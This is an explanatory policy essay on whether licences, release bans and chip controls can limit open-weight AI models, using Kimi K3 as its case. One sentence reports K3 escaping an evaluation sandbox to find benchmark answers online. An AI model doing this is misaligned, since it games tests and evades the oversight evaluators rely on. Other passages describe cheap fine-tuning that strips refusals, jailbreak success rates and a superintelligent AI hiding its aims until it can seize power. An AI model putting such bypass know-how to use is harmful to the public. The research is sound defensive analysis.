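# Can Controls on Training and Releasing AI Models Limit What Open-Weight Models Can Do?

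## What open weights are and what a rule can control

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, change and run. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and the public can use it only through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Governments and researchers have proposed controls on powerful models, from requiring permission to train them to limiting the publication of their weights. People disagree about whether such controls can limit what open-weight models do or only affect which company publishes the weights.

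Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared index scores and found that, at the start of December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo scored highest among the American ones. The other large Chinese developers are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi. The newest model from the French company Mistral ranked behind several of these developers' models in tests reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

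### Making, copying and running a set of weights

An AI model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, which pass numbers from one layer to the next. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first round of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

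In fine-tuning, the developer, or anyone else who has the weights, trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as legal drafting or refusing dangerous requests. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation.

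Inference means running a finished model to get answers. The weights no longer change, but the machine has to hold all of them in fast memory, which is a serious requirement for the largest models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may need them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the chips that do this work. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, put the price of that hardware at about 17 million yuan and its power draw at close to 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can carry.

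K3's weights come to about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A copy is exact, and making one doesn't require paying again for the chips or the months of training. A rule that works by making something expensive can therefore limit training and running a large model far more than it can limit sharing copies of one.

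Weights also differ from software source code, which a programmer can read line by line. A weights file contains tables of numbers, so a regulator who wants to know whether a model can write working attack code has to run the model and test it. A download also doesn't normally include what is needed to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who holds the weights can alter the model but could not recreate it from scratch, which is why "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open-source".

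### What people want open weights for

A hospital or law firm with its own copy of a model can keep its records on its own machines instead of sending them to a supplier. Researchers can examine the network, repeat one another's experiments and look for flaws that they could not see in a closed service. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Open models can also cost less. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) gives list prices per million tokens of output of $4.40 for Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, which GLM-5.2 beat on one web-design test. And no supplier can withdraw a model that the customer already holds. Businesses value this independence enough that 133 organisations had signed a letter defending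 open weights by late July 2026.

These benefits do not all come with the same model. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The cassava model is small, and a rule aimed at the most powerful systems need not affect it. K3 is one of the very large models, and most organisations that use it will rent it from a cloud company. Their data then goes to a third party, much as it would with a closed model, but they can still change hosts.

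### One model through five stages

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows where a rule could take hold, and on whom.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made the model by training K3 further, with substantially more computing power for that later phase than K3 had received. Moonshot also left material about cyberattacks out of the training data. At this stage, a government can regulate both the developer and the company that sells or rents it chips. The US government cannot license a laboratory in Beijing, for example, but it can restrict what Nvidia sells. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips.

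**Testing.** On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solved 81 per cent of the tasks. A version that kept the cyberattack material solved 90.5 per cent, and the older K3 solved 33.3 per cent. A law could require the developer to run such tests or let an outside evaluator run them. The results are more useful if they arrive before the weights are released. K3's weights became public on 27 July. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which evaluators test a model, to find a benchmark's answers online.

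**Release.** Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its apps and API on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, it was in practice a closed model. A release rule would bind the developer or the repository that hosts the weights. Repositories can also take models down. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can still find a copy posted elsewhere.

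**Modification.** Anyone with the file can fine-tune it, merge it with another model, connect it to tools so it can act by itself, or store each weight with fewer digits so it fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 models built from Qwen alone. A rule could apply to the person who makes the changes, the repository that hosts the result, and the cloud company that supplies the chips. But the repository and the cloud company would have difficulty detecting someone who works on private machines.

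**Use.** Six outside platforms and tools for running models, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, supported K3 on the day it came out, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). Cloud providers like these can know their customers and watch for abuse, so a government can require them to do both. Users remain answerable under ordinary criminal law, whatever model they use.

### What a developer gives up

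In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the powers a developer has over a model it hosts and note that the developer loses each of them over any copy that someone downloads.

| Control | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and investigate abuse | The developer sees nothing; a cloud host may see its own customers |
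| Filtering | Separate programs can block dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to filter |
| Account limits and bans | The developer can slow down or exclude a user | There is no account to ban |
| Updates | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Taking down the original posting leaves the copies in place |

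Moonshot still has all five powers over customers who use K3.1 Pro through its own service, but none over a company that runs the downloaded file in its own data centre. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcement is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

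The powers listed in the closed column often fail. Skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, after which the right-hand column applies to them as well. When a safeguard fails, the developer of a closed model can still notice the attack, repair the filter and shut out the attacker, but the publisher of an open model cannot.

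### Capability, safeguards and distribution

Toh and Jain criticize the debate over release for conflating how capable a system may become with who may obtain it. Safeguards are a third decision to consider alongside these two. Capability is what a competent user can make a model do, with or without safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using a capability for harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. Distribution is who holds the weights or can access the model.

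Moonshot reduced the model's capability by removing hacking material, which made the model worse at exploiting flaws. If the company had kept that material and trained the model to decline hacking requests, the model would have retained the skill, and only a safeguard would have limited its use. Posting the weights on Hugging Face changed the model's distribution but not the model itself.

A ban on release therefore does not make a model less capable. The developer can still use it, and so can customers of its hosted service. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still be able to fulfil them. A licence granted because of those refusals would depend on behaviour that anyone who downloads the model can change.

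### Ceiling, delay, reach and cost

A control on open models might change four things, and a rule that fails on one may still work on another.

The best open-weight model published so far sets the ceiling on what open-weight models can do. On Moonshot's exploit test, for example, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, so K3.1 Pro, at 81 per cent, stayed below a level already available. The uncut version, at 90.5 per cent, would have raised that level by almost five points. A developer that holds back a stronger model can keep the ceiling from rising but cannot lower it, because other developers' models are already public.

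Delay is the time before an open model reaches a given capability. Moonshot caused a short delay by holding back the weights for twelve days, and a compulsory testing period would cause a longer one. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was already about three months behind closed models in early December. How useful a delay is depends on what others do in that time, such as whether software companies find and fix the flaws that the model could exploit.

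Reach is the number of people who can run the model. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller distilled versions, some of which ran on a single Mac mini. K3 was released without smaller versions. 爱范儿 roughly estimates that its weights would fill the memory of at least 25 Mac minis, which would still be unlikely to run it at a usable speed. Few people can therefore run K3 themselves, and most of its reach comes from the cloud hosts.

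Cost is the price of using a model. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, about a third of the price of comparable closed models. If a government barred every host from offering K3, a user could still download the weights and get the same abilities, but would need 17 million yuan of hardware to run them.

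## The argument that release rules control only distribution

Critics of licensing argue that rules on training or publishing models cannot hold down the ceiling on open-weight models. They reason from three premises:

1. A licence based on safe behaviour certifies one version of a model, and anyone who downloads the weights can change that version.
2. If a rule stops one developer from publishing a capability, another developer outside the rule will produce and publish it.
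3. Nobody can recall weights after publication.

They conclude that a rule decides who supplies a capability, not whether open models have it.

According to this argument, a licence and a ban fail for different reasons. A regulator might license a model for release after tests in which it refuses every request for attack code. If a user then fine-tunes the refusals away, the model in use is no longer the one the regulator approved. If the regulator instead bans release and the developer keeps the weights private, users have no copy to alter. The critic must then show that somebody else will publish a comparable model. One publication is enough, because the copies stay in circulation whatever the regulator does next.

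*Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street, uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find serious software flaws, and at first gave access only to a small group of organisations so that they could prepare. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code from older open-weight models working in parallel. This only partly supports the premise about other suppliers, because the firms already knew that Mythos had found flaws in this code, which made their search easier. They were also skilled teams that built a system around the models, and an amateur might not have managed it.

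Both sides point out that copies of a released model cannot be recalled. Critics argue that a rule therefore fails permanently the first time someone gets around it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues instead that checks before release matter more because developers lose their means of intervening once they release a model.

### The licensing dispute of 2023

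Supporters of licensing recognised early on that models spread. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to report on their work, and enforce the standards, through licences if necessary. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A deployment licence, like drug approval, would require a developer to show that a model met the standards before offering it widely. A development licence would come earlier, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. The group reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of the time.

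Anderljung and colleagues called the spread of models the "Proliferation Problem". At the time, a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Other developers commonly matched a new result within one or two years. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and users posted them publicly within a week. They saw this as a reason to act earlier, by testing models before they spread, securing them against theft and holding back dangerous ones until "safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

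Their examples also show that matching a model is different from publishing an equivalent. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a stronger language model but did not release its weights. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about two years.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the proposal. On 10 July, Howard (2023) argued against it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* on grounds that match all three premises. In his view, a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so its maker cannot guarantee what people will do with it. Even an open model trained exactly like an approved closed one could never offer the same guarantees, because anyone could fine-tune it for new tasks. A company or government without access could train its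 own model for about $100 million or steal one, and anyone who had the weights could pass them on for free.

Howard also thought that governments could not enforce limits on computing power, because volunteers could pool their gaming chips over the internet. So far, though, the leading open-weight models have come from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. That suggests that only a limited number of organizations could publish such models, although several are outside American jurisdiction.

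Howard mainly objected that licensing would concentrate power by leaving the complete model with a few companies and giving everyone else a narrow, filtered service. This is hard to reconcile with Howard's other claim, that the attempt at control is "pointless and ineffective". If restrictions keep most people away from full models for long enough to concentrate power, they limit who can use those models. The claims can both hold if the rules bind the law-abiding public while rich companies, states and thieves get around them, but the rules would then still affect who can use the technology.

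Howard wanted governments to regulate use instead. They could hold people liable for harm, set rules for high-risk applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as machines that print DNA. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that society could block every harm at the point of use. They saw value in rules for particular sectors but expected them not to prevent some of the gravest risks, because criminals and hostile states do not comply with regulation as a hospital does.

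Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their scheme depended on training staying expensive. If millions of people could build such models, they wrote, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting against attacks. They also worried that companies would move to countries with looser rules. One answer was to regulate which models people in a country may use, wherever the developer is based.

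A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) applied the distinction between development and use to SB 1047, a California bill on powerful models. Howard urged legislators to regulate systems, not the models inside them. A committee of the state legislature then told Howard that the bill's definition of AI had been intended to mean systems.

### Where to regulate: three positions from 2026

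The dispute intensified again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Some people still support something close to licensing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that all models, including open-weight ones, should have to pass tests before entering the market.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, wants governments to police access and conduct without restricting the model file. A developer that gives weights away earns no revenue from them that an embargo could cut off. A company that sells access through an API can see new accounts, payments, disguised connections and patterns of requests. It may be what economists call the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent abuse at the lowest cost. Stout regards chip controls mainly as a way to buy time.

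Stout's leading example is the White House allegation that Moonshot built K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models through deceptive access. Anthropic has also disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those figures support Stout's view that the abuse happens through API access, but they also show how much of it an API owner can miss. Better policing of that access could slow imitators and so weaken the premise that someone else will soon match a closed model. It would do nothing about a person who runs K3 on private machines. Stout relies on defence against that threat, and argues that cheap open models can protect billions of devices that a $200-a-month subscription never will.

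Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, proposes that whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Buytaert makes developers responsible for testing and for the choice to release, and repositories for recording where a file came from and checking that it is intact. Companies that build products are responsible for deciding which data and tools the model can reach and when a person must approve an action, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences and a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

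Under this scheme, a government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that the block would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or channel. The second condition would require a government to investigate the premise about other suppliers for each model. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier, but thought one eventually would. The duties on product builders would do little against an attacker who builds a private agent, because the attacker sets the agent's permissions.

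In the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander is neutral on a ban but expects one. He argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster and then react strongly to the first one, so a ban will follow once criminals use open models for hacking and cause billions of dollars in damage. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up influence that AI safety advocates need elsewhere. He estimates that closed models lead by about six months, which would leave some time to prepare for what open models will do next. Raschka's comparison put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December, which would halve that time.

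This approach requires a small disaster to come before a large one. Alexander thinks that a superintelligent AI trying to seize power would give no such warning, because it would hide its intentions until it could succeed. With biological weapons, Alexander expects AI to double an attacker's effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack should come first. But such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, and Alexander admits that the small attack might not happen in time. Even if it did prompt a ban, nobody could recall the weights already released, and users could make those older models more capable with fine-tuning and better tools. Waiting therefore works only if no model released before the ban can do much more damage than the attack that prompted it.

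### The chance that someone publishes

How far other suppliers undermine a rule depends on how many there are and how likely each is to publish. Suppose that n developers can each make a model with a certain dangerous capability, and that each independently publishes it with probability p. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

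If each of five developers independently has a 20 per cent chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If a licence stops two of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, so a release is still almost as likely as not.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used this formula to study groups in which any member can act alone. They found that a harmful release can happen without bad motives. In their model, everyone wants the common good but estimates an action's value with some error, and the most optimistic member goes ahead. If the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, the chance that at least one of four members takes it is about half. They advise each member to require a higher estimated benefit when more people could act. A company competing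 for customers has less reason to follow that advice.

The assumption of independence ignores influences that developers share. Suppose the political climate favours openness half the time and opposes it the other half. Each developer publishes with probability 0.4 when the climate is favourable and never publishes when it isn't. Each still publishes 20 per cent of the time on average, but the chance of at least one release is now 46 per cent with five developers and 39 per cent with three, so stopping two of the five lowers that chance by only 7 percentage points.

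It also leaves out how developers respond to each other. With two competitors gone, the remaining three might see more customers to win. If each one's probability of publishing rose from 20 to 31 per cent, the licence would not have reduced the chance of a release. Their probabilities could also fall, because a developer that had depended on distilling the restricted models, or on fine-tuning their weights, might no longer be able to make an equivalent. If each probability fell to 10 per cent, the chance of a release would drop to 27 per cent.

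Giving every developer the same p is another simplification, and it may overstate the licence's effect. An American rule would bind American companies, some of which would have kept their best models closed anyway. Suppose that two licensed developers would each have published with probability 5 per cent and three foreign ones with probability 30 per cent. The average is still 20 per cent, but stopping the two licensed developers from publishing lowers the chance of a release only from 69 to 66 per cent.

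If p is the probability for one year and the developers decide afresh each year, the chance of a release within three years is 96 per cent with five developers and 87 per cent with three. The average wait for the first release is about a year and a half with five developers and two years with three. The licence has almost certainly failed to keep the capability out of open models permanently, but it has delayed it by about half a year.

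### What delay, reach and cost can still change

Even if a rule never reduces the most that open-weight models can do, the harm people do with them still depends on how soon they get the models, how many people get them, and how much the models cost to run. A criminal who cannot afford the hardware to run K3 may give up, or may rent access to it from a host that can close the account. Anyone who says that a rule controls distribution accepts that it can affect these things, and therefore the harm.

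However, some groups wait longer than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) modelled three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunists who misuse whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations. When a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute, and each group finds one at a rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

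Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Withholding the model therefore holds back defenders more than their most capable opponents. Opportunists have few other routes to the capability, so withholding the model denies them nearly all of it.

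Which effect matters more depends largely on how much harm opportunists do. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent where it was in the highest. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best most often overall, at 43.6 per cent, even though Commey assumed that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards. Removable safeguards still have some value because they deter some casual users. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not estimates of how often each policy would work in practice.

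A delay also helps only if defenders use it. Commey considers giving selected defenders the model before everyone else. If defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place, and adversaries take just over a year on average to find a substitute, a one-year head start has a 70 per cent chance of producing protection in time. With a head start of twelve days, which is how long Moonshot held back K3.1 Pro's weights, the chance would be 8 per cent. If defenders instead need two years on average and adversaries need three months, even a one-year head start gives only an 11 per cent chance, and extending it would barely help.

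Commey's model assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. It therefore leaves out the event critics of release rules most expect, in which one foreign developer publishes an equivalent that every group can get on the same day.

### Which premise each control attacks

| Control | Premise it attacks | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that resist removal, or training without dangerous material | A downloader can change the certified version | Reach, and the ceiling if restoring the capability is expensive |
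| Training licences and chip controls | Another developer will produce an equivalent | Delay, the cost of training and possibly the ceiling |
| Policing API accounts for distillation | Another developer will produce an equivalent | Delay |
| Testing or limited access before release | None, but it acts before copies become permanent | Delay |
| Duties on repositories and cloud hosts | None, but it makes permanent copies harder to find or run | Reach and cost |
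| Rules on products, users and sensitive infrastructure | None | The harm people do with a capability they already have |

Training licences and chip controls both challenge the same premise, but they reach different developers. A licence binds developers within a government's jurisdiction, while a chip control can also slow developers abroad if they depend on that country's hardware. Duties on repositories and hosts don't affect private copies, but MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that they would make a ban enforceable against much of the ordinary trade in models. An agreement between governments would leave fewer developers outside the rules, which would lower the chance that one of them publishes what the others have withheld.

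## Why safety training does not bind a downloaded model, and what might

Critics of release rules start from the premise that a downloader can change the model a regulator approved. Published tests strongly support this premise when the regulator approved the model because it refuses harmful requests. The premise is weaker when the developer kept the model from learning dangerous information, because a downloader then has to supply that information, which takes more data and work than removing refusals.

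### What refusal training changes

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on trillions of words of text, some of which describes how viruses spread or how attackers break into computers. The developer later collects dangerous requests and rewards the model for declining them. This changes the weights so that the model refuses similar requests, but the facts it would have used to answer are still in the weights.

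In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety group, removed the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights and compared them with the originals. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the larger Llama models did as well as before, or better, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The modified models also complied with dangerous requests far more often. Refusal training had affected when the models used their knowledge but had not removed it. The gap between the original and modified versions grew with model size, because larger models have more dangerous knowledge for refusals to cover. A regulator who relied on refusals would therefore depend on them most for the strongest models.

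Removing a model's refusals is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even thousands of steps of further training, each adjusting the weights once after a batch of examples, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because other people have already posted thousands of modified models. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel). *Guardrails Under Test*, from the CTC at West Point, reports a pilot test of such copies that found almost no guardrails left.

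Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Even if every user obeyed the law, a model could therefore lose the refusals that its licence depends on.

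### What CAISI found in Chinese open models

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much a refusal can depend on how a request is framed. CAISI gave the model thirty requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten tasks, with no openly malicious framing, that involved building working attacks on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The model never refused. A regulator who had used only the thirty requests would have thought the model's safeguards against hacking were fairly good.

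GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but many more than the American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The testers used only prompts and left the trained refusals in place, but someone running a private copy could remove them. Removing them would matter more for the biology questions than for the ten exploit tasks, none of which the model refused.

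Prompts alone can defeat the safeguards on some open models. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 for its *Security Stress Test* (2026) and found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every area, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model also worked unchanged. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the strongest refusals came from a few closed models. SecureBio points out that those refusals protect the public very little if an open model of similar ability answers freely.

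### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of training it to withhold what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons.

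The team took a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In one version, the team removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

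To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the original questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which a model rated each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and subjects outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

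The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, but the models remained substantially resistant. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those earlier defences, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

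The attack still took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need experts willing to write it. But if the first attacker posts the data or the retrained model, everyone else can download it instead of paying to make their own.

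Supplying the missing knowledge at the time of use defeats filtering much more easily. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Adding another defence, circuit breaking, made the models worse at using the supplied text. Every combination of defences failed when the team both retrained the model and gave it the text.

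How much this weakness matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find a dangerous document with a search tool, a person usually could too, so the model may add little. A model could still help by combining many documents and explaining them to a beginner. But experts search better than novices, so a model without knowledge of virology might choose poor sources or misread good ones. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

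Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. Removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no rare facts to be offensive or agree to a harmful request, whereas a laboratory procedure may appear in only a few documents. The team also tried adding deliberately wrong biology to the training data, but the filtered models then often scored higher on the hazardous questions.

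The evidence from other models is mixed. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's data was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues, but developers publish too little about their filters to show why. The developers of Evo 2, an open model for biological research, left dangerous pathogens out of its training data. But Scale, an AI data company, and several research groups found that harmful knowledge may remain in the model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. A model might infer some of the removed information from related material that the filter allows.

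### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Filtering requires a developer to plan before pre-training, the most expensive stage, so defences that work on a finished model would be much more convenient. In unlearning, the developer trains the model to perform badly on a chosen subject. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes dangerous material and is meant to leave its handling of other text unchanged. Some developers also simulate an attacker during training and adjust the model until the attack stops working.

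These defences tend to do better in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outside teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

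One explanation, from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), is that safety training suppresses or overwrites dangerous knowledge without removing it, because the same weights also hold ordinary knowledge. Later training can then bring the dangerous knowledge back, even if the new data is unrelated to it.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think it is too early to give up on these methods and want developers to invest in them. But the post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that a safeguard protects a model partly by requiring attackers to have engineering skill, which AI agents increasingly supply. If an attacker's own AI can do the engineering, the safeguard can only make the attack more expensive. A downloaded model's defences would stay as they were on release day while the tools for attacking it improved.

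### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also removes knowledge that some users need for legitimate work. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reason to want a model that understands dangerous viruses. The developer could train a separate unfiltered model for trusted customers, but would then have to pay for training twice.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project by the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, proposed a way to get both models from one training run. Most layers in a language model contain a large block of weights that processes each token. The team kept this core block and added a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. For an input x, the combined output is

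core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training program reaches a batch of virology text, it always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Much of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. Before an open release, the developer would delete the module from the file. Just setting m to 0 would not be enough, because anyone with the file could set it back to 1.

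To see how well this worked, the team used a measure called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model does. In the first experiment, the team trained a very small model on two million children's stories and gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. Without the deadlines module, the ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on them. The ratio for stories about aliens, whose module was left in, was 0.99. The ratio for ordinary stories fell slightly, to an average of 0.94. General knowledge of English is enough to predict much of any story, so a ratio of 0.61 doesn't mean that the model retained 61 per cent of what it had learned about deadlines.

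The more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Removing a module again worked about as well as filtering. Producing all five versions by filtering (one with none of the subjects and one with each) would have taken five times as much training. Removing modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the team labelled only half the training data by subject, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter had let the unlabelled dangerous text through. In the modular model, similar unlabelled text seems to have mostly trained the module that already specialised in it. This could be a considerable advantage,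 because real training collections are too large to label perfectly.

Roland and colleagues also retrained the models to see whether the removed knowledge came back. It returned about as slowly as in filtered models, while a model given conventional unlearning recovered most of it. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as O'Brien and colleagues, and they expect more data to bring back at least part of the knowledge. A user could probably also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, since that works on filtered models.

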